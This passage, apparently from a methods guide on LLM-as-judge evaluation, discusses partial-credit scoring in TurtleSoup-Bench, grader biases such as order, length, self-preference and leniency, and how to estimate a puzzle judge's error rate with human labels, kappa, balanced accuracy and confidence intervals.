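A cap of two or three submissions per game limits this. TurtleSoup-Bench avoids the problem by giving no rulings during play and scoring one summary at the end, but its players cannot fix an explanation that is missing only one detail.

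### Partial credit in TurtleSoup-Bench

Zhou and colleagues score that summary with DeepSeek-R1. The grader splits the hidden explanation into two to five points of logic and three to eight details, with more points for longer texts. For each point, it finds the closest match in the player's summary and rates the similarity from 0 to 1. A similarity below 0.5 earns nothing, one of at least 0.8 earns full credit, and anything in between keeps its value. The grader also compares the whole summary with the whole explanation. The overall score is

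$$S=0.3\,S_{\text{logic}}+0.3\,S_{\text{details}}+0.4\,S_{\text{conclusion}}$$

Suppose a player writes that the child threatened Ah Xing because it took him for a schoolboy, and that he was flattered to look so young. With invented similarities, the points might come out like this:

| Point | Similarity | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: the child took him for a pupil | 0.95 | 1 |
| Logic: a pupil is far younger than he is | 0.60 | 0.60 |
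| Logic: looking young pleased him | 0.85 | 1 |
| Detail: he is nearly 30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Detail: the child asked which class he was in | 0.40 | 0 |
| Detail: the child threatened to fetch a big brother | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Taking the average of each group gives 0.87 for logic and 0.23 for details. If the grader rates the conclusion at 0.80, the overall score is

$$0.3(0.87)+0.3(0.23)+0.4(0.80)\approx 0.65$$

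So a player that has solved the puzzle gets 65 out of 100, mostly because it left out details that don't matter. Four experienced human players averaged 68 to 75 under the same scoring, depending on the type of story. They may have lost some of their points for giving short answers rather than for failing to solve the puzzles.

The thresholds also magnify small differences. If the grader rates one logic point at 0.50 instead of 0.49, the credit jumps from 0 to 0.5 and the overall score for this puzzle rises by five points.

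The conclusion score has the largest weight and is based on a single broad comparison. When Zhou and colleagues removed the player's periodic review of the evidence, the overall score fell by 5.38 points, and the conclusion score accounted for nearly all of that drop. It fell by 12.35 points, or 4.94 after weighting. The details score fell by 2.58, and the logic score rose slightly, from 54.72 to 55.91.

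Partial credit can also rank players differently from a count of solved cases. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (Zhong, Xie and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 scored explanations of the murderer's actions and motives against reference answers. GPT-4V and Gemma3-27B scored almost the same, 26.4 and 26.9 out of 100, but GPT-4V named the right murderer in 24.2% of final votes and Gemma3-27B in only 15.8%. An evaluation that gives partial credit should therefore also report the solve rate.

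A finer scale doesn't necessarily make the grader more accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models check medical and scientific answers against written criteria, using either true/false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings separated answers that the verdicts left tied. But in all four settings, ratings from GPT-OSS-20B, the larger grader, agreed less well than its verdicts did with labels from three stronger models.

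### Order of presentation

Research on the biases of graders goes back to MT-Bench, in which Zheng and colleagues (2023) had language models compare chatbots' answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) gives the study's main result as over 80% agreement between strong models and human preferences. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the study also reported biases involving the order of the answers, their length and the grader's own outputs.

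Order effects are still large when graders compare two answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four graders 1,200 pairs of summaries each, in both orders, and required them to choose the better summary. GPT-OSS-120B picked the same position both times, and so changed its preferred summary, in 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. Allowing "equal" as an answer makes such counts harder to interpret, because a grader may then answer "equal" in one order and choose a summary in the other.

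The preferred position depends on the model and the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the pairs of summaries on which three graders' choices depended on the order:

| Grader | Order-dependent pairs | Chose the first both times | Chose the second both times | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

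GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred the second summary here, but in Yagubyan's tests it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks. So a builder can't correct for order by assuming that a grader always favours the same position.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), which compares video edits by people and by AI systems, the human edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. The average is 37.9%, against 62.1% for the AI edits. Repeating a comparison in the same order gave the same verdict 83–87% of the time, so repetition alone would have made the bias look like a reliable preference. Averaging corrects the overall win rate but doesn't show which edit is better when the verdict flips with the order.

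A judge that is given the truth and answers one question with one word mostly avoids order bias, because it has no second answer to compare. The order of the labels in its prompt could still affect it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that the order of the score options or the criteria can bias a grader even when it scores a single answer. The paper averages over several orders to reduce the effect. A builder could test for the bias by asking the judge 100 questions with the labels listed as "yes, no, both, irrelevant", then repeating the questions with the labels reversed and counting how many answers change.

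### Length and style

A grader without a reference answer can depend heavily on presentation. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to score bare positions such as "yes" or "agree", and it rated them very low, apparently because it had little else to assess. They used fuller answers in the main tests and limited them to 100 words so that longer ones wouldn't have an advantage.

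Length affects the judge less when it has a reference answer, but the scoring rules can still favor long answers. In TurtleSoup-Bench, the grader looks for the best match for each true point and does not lower the logic or details score for false points. A player can therefore list "he is about 20", "he is about 30" and "he is about 40" and get credit for the right one. Only the comparison of the conclusions might catch this. Limiting the length of submissions and rejecting incompatible claims would remove most of the incentive to list multiple guesses.

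An intermediate question is usually too short for length to matter, but its wording can still influence the answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment using logically equivalent mathematics problems with definite answers. When a question contained a word such as "more", "less" or "equal", models' answers leaned towards that word. A judge could make the same mistake with "Is Ah Xing more than 25?" and "Is Ah Xing less than 25?", so such pairs belong in the consistency tests.

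### Preference for the grader's own or related models

A grader that gives its own outputs high scores may be biased, or the outputs may really be better. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories* separates the two by comparing graders on the same model's outputs. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the preference for a model family as

$$\Delta_{\text{self}}=\text{win rate from the related grader}-\text{average win rate from the other graders}$$

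If a model family's outputs are better, every grader should give them a higher win rate, and the difference between the rate from the family's own grader and the rate from the others should stay near zero. The difference was +3.80 percentage points for Gemma, +2.63 for Llama and −2.78 for Qwen, so Qwen was harder on its own family than the other graders were.

The evidence of bias is stronger when a model grades itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer more favourably than outside graders did. Showing or hiding the models' names changed the effect by only about 8%, so hiding them does little to reduce the bias. Graders also favoured answers from their own family by a similar amount. But that figure includes the graders' ratings of their own answers, so we can't tell from it whether graders favour other models in their family.

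One suggested cause of self-preference is that models favour text that is easy for them to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing graders' own outputs with other outputs that were equally predictable to them. Its measure is above 1 when graders favour their own outputs. For the most predictable quarter of texts, it was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one, so predictability can't explain all of the bias, at least for code.

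Two other studies found no clear preference for related models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared three models' answers to the same questions and subtracted both the human ratings and the average opinion of unrelated graders. The remaining preferences were between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, no larger than chance would produce. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong tendency for graders to pass their own family more often. On this evidence, it is safest not to use the same model as player and judge. Avoiding the whole family is also sensible, but less important.

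Giving the judge a reference answer doesn't reliably remove self-preference bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found the bias both with and without references. In most cases, adding references changed the size of the bias significantly.

A puzzle judge could favour a related player in its one-word answers too. If both run on the same model, they may interpret an ambiguous question the same way, which would make the judge's answer more useful to the player. They may also misread the story in the same way, which could lead the judge to accept a wrong submission. None of these studies tested a judge that answers questions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

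In the tests by Yue and colleagues, Grok-4.1-fast judged its own games in both mathematics and the puzzles. It came first in mathematics with 76.9%, two problems ahead of GPT-5-mini. Grok wasn't a player in their tests with other judges for either task, so those tests can't show whether it benefited from judging itself.

Their webpage task is a rough check on another model family. When they replaced the judge qwen-vl-max with gemini-2.5-flash, the Qwen player's score fell by 22.2 points, and the other three players' scores fell by an average of 21.8. If the Qwen judge had strongly favoured the Qwen player, that player's score should have fallen noticeably more than the others. The comparison is imperfect because the model that wrote the opening description also changed.

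### Leniency

The same change of judge lowered all four players' scores by 16 to 26 points, a drop much larger than any kinship effect within it. Much of the drop could be because the new judge was less generous, though the new opening descriptions may also have made the task harder.

An older study gives a simple way to describe leniency. *Judging the Judges* (2024) assumes that a grader gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise answers "correct" with probability $P_+$, whatever the answer. This gives

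$$\text{wrong answers accepted}=(1-P_c)P_+,\qquad \text{right answers rejected}=(1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

The estimates for GPT-4 were 0.87 and 0.69, so it would accept about 9% of wrong answers and reject about 4% of right ones. For Llama2-70B they were 0.66 and 0.99, so it would accept about a third of wrong answers and reject almost no right ones. These models are long out of date, but the calculation is still useful because two judges with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes.

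Leniency affects both of a puzzle judge's jobs. During the game, a lenient judge answers "yes" to ideas that are only close to the truth, as the judge in the brothers game did when it confirmed the squeezing. At the end, it accepts incomplete explanations. The judge can't work out from the solution alone how closely a submission has to match it.

A judge can become more lenient when it checks several criteria at once. Zhang and colleagues found that checking all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Their smaller grader, Qwen2.5-3B, also became more likely to mark a criterion as met at every position in the list, especially the early and middle ones. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Liao and colleagues also found judges more lenient with a full set of rules than with one rule at a time. Both results favour checking each required point in a separate call.

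### Strict, neutral and permissive rules

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much verdicts depend on the instructions about evidence. They gave the graders the same answers and criteria under three versions of the prompt:

- **Conservative:** A condition counts as met only if it is directly visible in the answer. Indirect or ambiguous support counts as failure.
- **Neutral:** The prompt has no extra instruction.
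- **Permissive:** A condition also counts as met if the answer as a whole reasonably supports it. The grader must not demand details that the criterion doesn't explicitly require.

Suppose the author requires the point that Ah Xing was pleased to look young, and a player writes only that he "was flattered that the child saw him as a schoolboy". Under the conservative rule, the judge rejects this answer because the player never mentions youth, while under the permissive rule, the judge accepts it because there is hardly another reason to be flattered. But even a permissive judge should reject the first submission in the brothers game if the required points include that the narrator wanted to fill both sides of the bed.

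Stability here means the share of verdicts that stayed the same under all three rules. In seven of eight settings, true/false verdicts were most stable when the grader gave its verdict before its explanation. That order also gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings. Checking all the criteria in one call reduced stability in six of them.

Ratings from 0 to 10 looked more stable than true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings, but the stability measure favours ratings. A rating that moves from 6 to 4 loses only 0.2 of its stability score, while a verdict that changes from true to false loses all of it.

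The verdict-first result seems to conflict with the evidence for letting a judge reason before it answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. Their graders had only 3 and 20 billion parameters, and checking whether a text meets a stated criterion usually takes less inference than answering a new question about a story. Giving the verdict first also made the graders mark more criteria as met, both rightly and wrongly. A builder should test both orders on rulings, since the best order for answers may not be the best for rulings.

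These tests measure how much the rules change the verdicts but don't show which rule is most accurate. For a puzzle judge, the permissive wording with an explicit list of required points seems the best one to start with, because it lets the puzzle's author decide which details matter. It would still need to be checked against human rulings.

### Hard items without a reference answer

Several of these biases are stronger when the right verdict is unclear. The survey on reward modelling reports that order effects are greatest when two answers are close in quality. In the rubric-based study, self-preference grew with output length, which the paper attributes to longer outputs being harder to evaluate.

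Graders also tend to take a side on questions that have no right answer. Radharapu and colleagues gave five models questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves but much more likely to take a side when they judged two opposing answers, even though they could declare a tie. In early trials, GPT-4o was more likely to stay neutral when the prompt explicitly offered that option. This is another reason to let a puzzle judge answer "unknown" to questions that the reference leaves open.

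A grader can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on pairs of conversations about the same documents, with one flaw planted in one turn of the worse conversation. A model got credit only if it picked the better conversation, found the flawed turn and named the type of flaw. Weaker models often named the same type of flaw regardless of what was wrong. Rewriting the prompt for a middling model didn't make it as good as the best models at the same price.

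A builder can use the same idea for rulings by having the judge privately record which required point is missing whenever it rules "incorrect". A reviewer can then check the reason as well as the ruling, and the player still sees only one word.

Some apparent errors on hard items are mistakes in the labels. Tang and colleagues removed the pairs that were hardest for the models, after a human audit and a separate training experiment both showed that some of these pairs had unreliable labels. When every judge fails on the same submission, the reference may be wrong.

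### Training and panels

Training a model as a grader can reduce some of these biases. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters in three stages. It first learned to apply explicit criteria. It then learned to prefer verdicts that didn't depend on the order, length or format of the answers. Finally, it received rewards for reaching the same conclusion whether it scored two answers separately or compared them directly.

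| Agreement with reference labels | Human labels | JudgeLM test set | FairJudge's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.63% | 73.84% | 66.35% |
| Without the debiasing stage | 75.70% | 77.58% | 68.15% |
| All three stages | 76.83% | 78.82% | 71.50% |

The debiasing stage added only 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points on the human labels and the JudgeLM test set, where most of the gain came from the other two stages. On FairJudge's own benchmark, which came from the same process as the training data, it added 3.4 points, most of the total gain. Training raised agreement between separate scores and direct comparisons from 60.6% to 65.5% of cases, leaving about a third in conflict.

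The trained model could also give its decision without writing out its reasoning. This cut the time for 1,000 comparisons from almost 17 minutes to 79 seconds, and Yang and colleagues report only a marginal loss of performance. For a puzzle judge, training on the order of answers would do little, but training on examples of complete and incomplete explanations might make it less lenient.

Panels are easier to set up. *CAREBench* combined three graders with unequal weights. Its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.55, compared with 0.50 with equal weights. The gain is modest, and graders that share their errors can still outvote a correct one. But a panel needs far fewer model calls for rulings than for answers, because a game of 20 rounds may contain only one or two submissions.

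## Measuring the judge's error rate before use

Published error rates come from judges with other prompts, puzzles and players, so they are a poor guide to a new judge's error rate. To measure that rate, a builder has to compare a sample of the judge's answers with answers from people, preferably before the main evaluation, because an error found later means replaying games.

### Complaints about an unchecked judge

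*TurtleBench* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game in which people solved situation puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged their guesses. In two weeks, over 4,000 people made more than 26,000 guesses about 32 stories. Players complained that the judge's rulings were unreasonable, so Yu and colleagues turned the guesses into a test for judges.

They first removed duplicates, questions that none of the labels could answer, and guesses too vague to judge. They then set out to label 4,448 guesses as correct, incorrect or unknown, but the annotators often couldn't tell "incorrect" from "unknown". In one puzzle, a man drinks turtle soup in a restaurant and then shoots himself. A player guessed that a man had kept the turtle. The solution doesn't mention an owner, so both labels are reasonable. The team therefore merged "unknown" into "incorrect".

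Merging made the labels more stable, but it hid a kind of error that matters to players. In another story, the narrator steps into a lift "absent-mindedly" on the way to school, and a player guessed that the narrator doesn't like going to school. The story doesn't settle this, but the guess has the merged label "incorrect". A judge that answers "incorrect" passes the test, although it has ruled out something that could be true.

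The team then dropped every guess that all the models had answered correctly, which left 1,699. A second check of the labels reduced these to 1,532. The table shows the accuracy of five of the nine judges on this harder set:

| Judge | Chinese original | Chinese, with two worked examples | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.7% | 87.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 89.5% | 84.3% |
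| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.8% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 79.8% | 80.7% | 68.4% |
| o1-mini | 73.7% | not tested | 75.1% |

An accuracy of 87–89% sounds poor for a judge that has the solution, but it leaves out the 2,749 guesses that every model got right. With two worked examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about 161 errors. Adding back the easy guesses gives an error rate of

$$\frac{161}{1{,}532+2{,}749}\approx 3.8\%$$

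The same calculation gives 4.4% for GPT-4o without examples. Both figures exclude the vague guesses and the 167 the team dropped in the second check. If Claude had got all 167 wrong, its error rate would be about 7.4%.

A hard set is better for choosing between judges. GPT-4o led o1-mini by 14 percentage points on the hard guesses, but by only about 5 when the easy ones were included. But a builder needs the natural mix of questions to learn how often players will get a wrong answer.

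These models are old, so their scores matter less now than how easily the scores changed. Llama-3.1-405B ranked in the middle in Chinese but first in English. Yu and colleagues also retested o1-preview on 65 guesses that it had apparently misjudged and seven other models had judged correctly. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, it judged 29 of them correctly. The model ran at a temperature of 1, so chance may account for some of the change. A builder should test the judge with the language, prompt and settings of the real evaluation.

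### Sampling and labelling the questions

The following procedure suits a judge that answers with labels:

1. Fix the judge's model, prompt and settings, then play pilot games with each of the players.
2. Draw questions at random from the logs, covering every puzzle and both early and late rounds.
3. Give two people everything the judge saw, but hide its answers and the players' names.
4. Have each person choose the best label and note any other label that the rules allow.
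5. Have a third person settle disagreements.
6. Compare the results with the judge's answers. An answer is wrong if the rules don't allow it, and borderline if they allow it but another label is better.

The questions should come from real games because questions a builder writes tend to be too clear. Few builders would think to ask whether the narrator in the brothers puzzle wanted the body as "a physical barrier or weight". A builder who changes the judge's prompt after seeing the errors should test it on a new sample, since the new prompt may fix only the questions that led to the change.

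Borderline answers need their own category. When a player asks whether Ah Xing had met the child before, "no" and "irrelevant" are both defensible. Counting one of them as an error can make the judge look worse than it is, while counting both as correct can hide that the rules are unclear. The builder can report the error rate with and without the borderline answers.

People who see the judge's answer tend to adopt it. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing people a model's suggestions moved their labels towards the model's but did not make the annotators faster. Scoring the model against these labels raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

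*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found a much smaller effect. When two annotators labelled the emotions in short texts without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. That trial began with only 40 texts, so the larger experiment is better evidence. Both used subjective labels, and the effect may be weaker when people can look up the answer in a hidden truth. But for a few hundred questions, hiding the judge's answers adds little work.

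People also make mistakes, and the judge's answers can help to find them. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026) saw the model's labels only after making their own first judgement. In several cases, the model's label reflected an inference they had missed, such as that a speaker who complains "This doesn't look vegetarian!" is probably vegetarian. But if people review only the cases where their labels differ from the judge's, every label they change moves towards the judge's answer. The builder should therefore report agreement before and after the review, and recheck some cases where the labels matched.

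### Agreement, kappa and balanced accuracy

Suppose people have labelled 300 questions and the judge gave these answers (the numbers are invented):

| Correct label | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Judge: unknown | Total | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 87 | 2 | 1 | 90 | 96.7% |
| no | 3 | 176 | 1 | 180 | 97.8% |
| unknown | 2 | 6 | 22 | 30 | 73.3% |
| Total | 92 | 184 | 24 | 300 | 95.0% |

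*Agreement* is the share of questions on which the judge and the people gave the same label. Here, agreement is (87 + 176 + 22)/300, or 95%, and the judge error rate is the remaining 5%.

*Cohen's kappa* adjusts agreement for matches that could happen by chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if the two sides chose labels at random, each keeping its own totals. For this table,

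$$P_e=\frac{90}{300}\cdot\frac{92}{300}+\frac{180}{300}\cdot\frac{184}{300}+\frac{30}{300}\cdot\frac{24}{300}\approx 0.47$$

so kappa is (0.95 − 0.47)/(1 − 0.47), or about 0.91. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the judge's accuracy on each label. Here the three accuracies are 96.7%, 97.8% and 73.3%, which average 89.3%. This is lower than the agreement because the judge often fails to recognise "unknown", and that label has the same weight as the others even though it is the correct label for only 30 questions.

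A judge that answered "no" to all of these questions would have 60% agreement but a kappa of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 33%, so agreement alone would make it look better than it is.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 15 of 300 questions and "no" for the rest, and the judge gets 7 of the 15 and 278 of the 285 right. Agreement is still 95%, but kappa is only 0.46. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a real case in which graders agreed on a high percentage of items but had low kappas because one label was far more common.

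Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge because it doesn't depend on how common each label is. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 others, while judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but judge A has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

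Their choice of judge A makes sense when the aim is to compare how often different models break the rule. It makes less sense for a judge that answers a player, because the player acts on each answer. If these were "yes" answers in a game, 133 of judge A's 196 (68%) would be false, compared with 59% of judge B's, so neither judge would be usable. A builder should publish the whole table so that readers can also work out how far to trust each answer. In the table of 300 questions, 87 of the judge's 92 "yes" answers (about 95%) are right.

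Overall figures can also hide weak spots on particular criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three graders checked seven criteria for safe replies to people with psychosis. Their overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, but their kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A puzzle judge may have similar trouble with some types of question, such as those about motives or those in two parts, so the builder should count errors by question type as well as by label.

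### How well people agree with each other

Agreement between the two labellers helps to interpret the judge's result, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, the average kappa between people was 0.80.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other, using five experts and 135 submissions. On whether a submission relied on memorised knowledge, the kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, and the judge's kappa with their combined labels was 0.77. The combined labels should contain fewer errors than any one expert's, so this comparison slightly favours the judge. But the judge's kappas with individual experts, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 over the whole study, also support the conclusion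 that it agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other.

Low human agreement on situation puzzles is a sign that the rules or the reference still need work, so it isn't enough for a judge to match it.

### What 300 questions can show

If a judge agrees with people on 95% of 300 questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$95\%\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{300}}\approx 95\%\pm 2.5\text{ percentage points}$$

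The true figure could therefore easily be 93% or 97%. Finding no errors would still leave some doubt, because a judge with an error rate of 1% has a $0.99^{300}$ chance, or about 5%, of getting all 300 questions right. This is the basis of the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ answers without an error.

| Questions checked | Uncertainty at 95% agreement | Upper limit if there are no errors |
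|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±2.5 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.3% |

Even a 1% error rate would put at least one wrong answer in about 18% of 20-question games, if errors are independent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says readers should ask how thoroughly a study looked for adverse effects. The same applies to measuring a judge's error rate, since a labeller who skims the hidden truth will miss errors.

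The intervals also assume that the questions are independent, but questions from the same game often aren't, because a judge that misreads the story may get several answers wrong. Suppose the 300 questions come from 15 games of 20 questions each, and errors within a game have a correlation of 0.05. They then carry about as much information as 154 independent questions, and the uncertainty grows from 2.5 to 3.4 points. Taking six or seven questions from each of 46 puzzles would reduce the problem. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* allows for this in one of its measures with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole submissions instead of single labels. A builder can resample whole puzzles in the same way.

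Estimates for rare labels are much less certain. In the table of 300 questions, the judge recognised 22 of 30 "unknown" cases, or 73%, but the uncertainty is about 16 points either way. The builder can check extra answers of a rare type and then weight the results by how often the judge gives each answer:

$$\text{error rate}=\sum_{\ell}(\text{share of the judge's answers that are }\ell)\times(\text{error rate among the checked }\ell\text{ answers})$$

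Each game has only a few final submissions, so rulings on them need a separate sample. Correct submissions may be especially scarce. The best player solved only 14 of Yue and colleagues' 46 puzzles, so the builder may have to write some correct submissions by hand. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 correct and 10 incorrect items and using the results to help decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two groups.

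### The MT-InfoSeek audit

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* includes one of the fullest published checks of judges that answer questions. It covers the judges for both of MT-InfoSeek's free-form tasks, Twenty Questions and the clinical tasks. The Twenty Questions judge may answer "pass", and the clinical judge may answer "Not sure" instead of matching the question to an item.

| Check | Twenty Questions | Clinical tasks |
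|---|---|---|
| The same judge answers again | 91.9–95.6% | 94.0–97.7% |
| Two judge models answer the same questions | 93.4–94.1% | 94.0% |
| A person labels the questions without seeing the answers | 90.7–96.0% | not reported |
| A person reviews the judge's answers | not reported | 85–91% correct |
| Two reference models agree on a definite yes or no | 99.9% | not reported |

In the repeat test for Twenty Questions, each judge answered every question three times at a temperature of 0.6, and consistency was measured by how often all three answers matched. Most of the variation involved "pass". In the clinical tasks, between 81% and 96% of the inconsistent cases were shifts to or from "Not sure". GPT-5-mini was more consistent on these tasks (97.3–97.7%) than the newer GPT-5.4 (94.0–94.1%). These figures do not measure whether the answers were correct.

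Two other judges, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, answered 545 questions that Qwen3-30B had already answered. GPT-5-mini agreed with Qwen3-30B on 93.4% of them, and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94.1%. Again, most disagreements were about whether a question deserved a definite answer.

A graduate-level annotator then labelled 300 questions without seeing any of the judges' answers. Half were about animals, places and food, and half were about general objects:

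| Judge | Animals, places and food | General objects | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 90.7% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.3% | 94.0% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

With 150 questions in each group, one disagreement changes a figure by 0.7 points, so the small differences between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance. There was also only one annotator, whose mistakes are counted as judge errors.

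Some of the disagreements were real errors. When the hidden target was T-Rex and the player asked whether it was a living thing, Qwen3-30B and GPT-5-mini answered "no", while GPT-5.4 and the annotator answered "yes". The two judges may have answered "no" because T-Rex is extinct, but in Twenty Questions "living thing" normally separates animals and plants from objects. A player that relies on the "no" will rule out every animal. A majority vote of the three judges would also have given the wrong answer.

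The correct answer is less clear in other cases. Qwen3-30B answered "no" when asked whether a Christmas tree is a living thing, while the other two judges and the annotator chose "pass". It answered "yes" when asked whether Mount Rushmore is man-made, and the others again chose "pass".

### Why the 0.1% error rate is too low

GPT-5-mini disagreed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 0.1% of the 1,669 questions where those two models gave the same definite "yes" or "no". This is the lowest error rate in the audit. The judge made no identifiable error in 110 of the 111 games in this check, although the player failed in 72%.

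Requiring the two reference models to agree removes most of the hard questions. If one answers "yes" and the other "pass", the question doesn't count, and neither does one on which both answer "pass". But these are the questions on which judges most often go wrong. Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. If 90% of questions are clear and the judge gets 0.1% of them wrong, while 10% are unclear and it gets 45% of those wrong, its overall error rate is

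$$0.9\times 0.001+0.1\times 0.45\approx 4.6\%$$

That is close to GPT-5-mini's 5.3% disagreement with the annotator.

The reference models can also make the same mistakes as the judge. If both had answered "no" about T-Rex, the check would have marked GPT-5-mini's "no" as correct. If they had disagreed, it would have excluded the question. It would have recorded the error only if both had answered "yes".

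The paper concludes that the judge's errors can't explain the players' failure rate. This is convincing for plain mistakes on clear questions, but less certain for borderline answers. If 5% of answers are open to dispute, about 64% of 20-question games will contain at least one disputable answer. Many of those answers will do no harm, but the audit doesn't measure how many.

### Errors that depend on the player

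For the clinical tasks, the audit reports separate results for two players:

| Player | Correct | Clear mismatch | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 9% | 6% |

If this difference is real, the comparison may be unfair to Qwen3-30B, because the judge's mistakes lower its score more. Assuming independent errors, 61% of its ten-question games would include at least one clear mismatch, compared with 40% for GPT-5. Reporting only the overall error rate of 7% would hide this difference.

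This can happen even if the judge doesn't favour a player, because GPT-5's questions may be clearer. One mismatch in the audit came from a question about unsteady movement with falls, which the judge matched to an item about the cause of an abnormal gait. A player whose questions are often close to an item on the pathway will get more mismatches. A player shouldn't receive a false match when "Not sure" was available, even if asking clear questions is arguably part of the skill being tested. Another possible reason is that GPT-5-mini, the judge in the main clinical experiments, comes from the same family as GPT-5 and may interpret its wording more accurately.

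The audit is too small to show whether the difference is real. It covers 200 answers, apparently about 100 per player, so the difference in correct answers is

$$6\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.91\times 0.09}{100}+\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{100}}\approx 6\pm 9\text{ percentage points}$$

The true difference could be from 3 points in Qwen3-30B's favour to 15 points in GPT-5's. The audit would need about 450 answers per player to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point difference.

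Larger differences do occur among graders. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B decide whether two models' answers to biology questions were correct. Its results correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 76% on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 59% on Gemma 3's. This difference is too large to be chance, and it is enough to make the worse model look better. A second grader, Mistral Large, showed the same pattern, so Gemma judging its own family can't be the only cause. Neither grader showed a clear difference in mathematics. Fiedler recommends reporting a grader's quality separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and warns that an interval for the difference that contains zero doesn't prove the grader treats the models equally.

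Checking 450 answers per player is a lot of work when a player asks at most 920 questions over 46 puzzles. It takes less work to have two strong models answer every question from the logs and have people check the answers where either model disagrees with the judge. People should also check a random sample of the remaining answers from each player, since all three models could make the T-Rex mistake on the same question.

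## How judge errors change the scores, and how to report them

A judge that gets 95% of its answers right can still make an error in many games, because it answers up to 20 questions in each. If it gets a share $e$ of its answers wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all $n$ answers in a game are right is $(1-e)^n$.

| Judge error rate | 10 answers all right | 20 answers all right | 30 answers all right | Wrong answers in 46 games of 20 questions |
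|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% | 46 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 1 |

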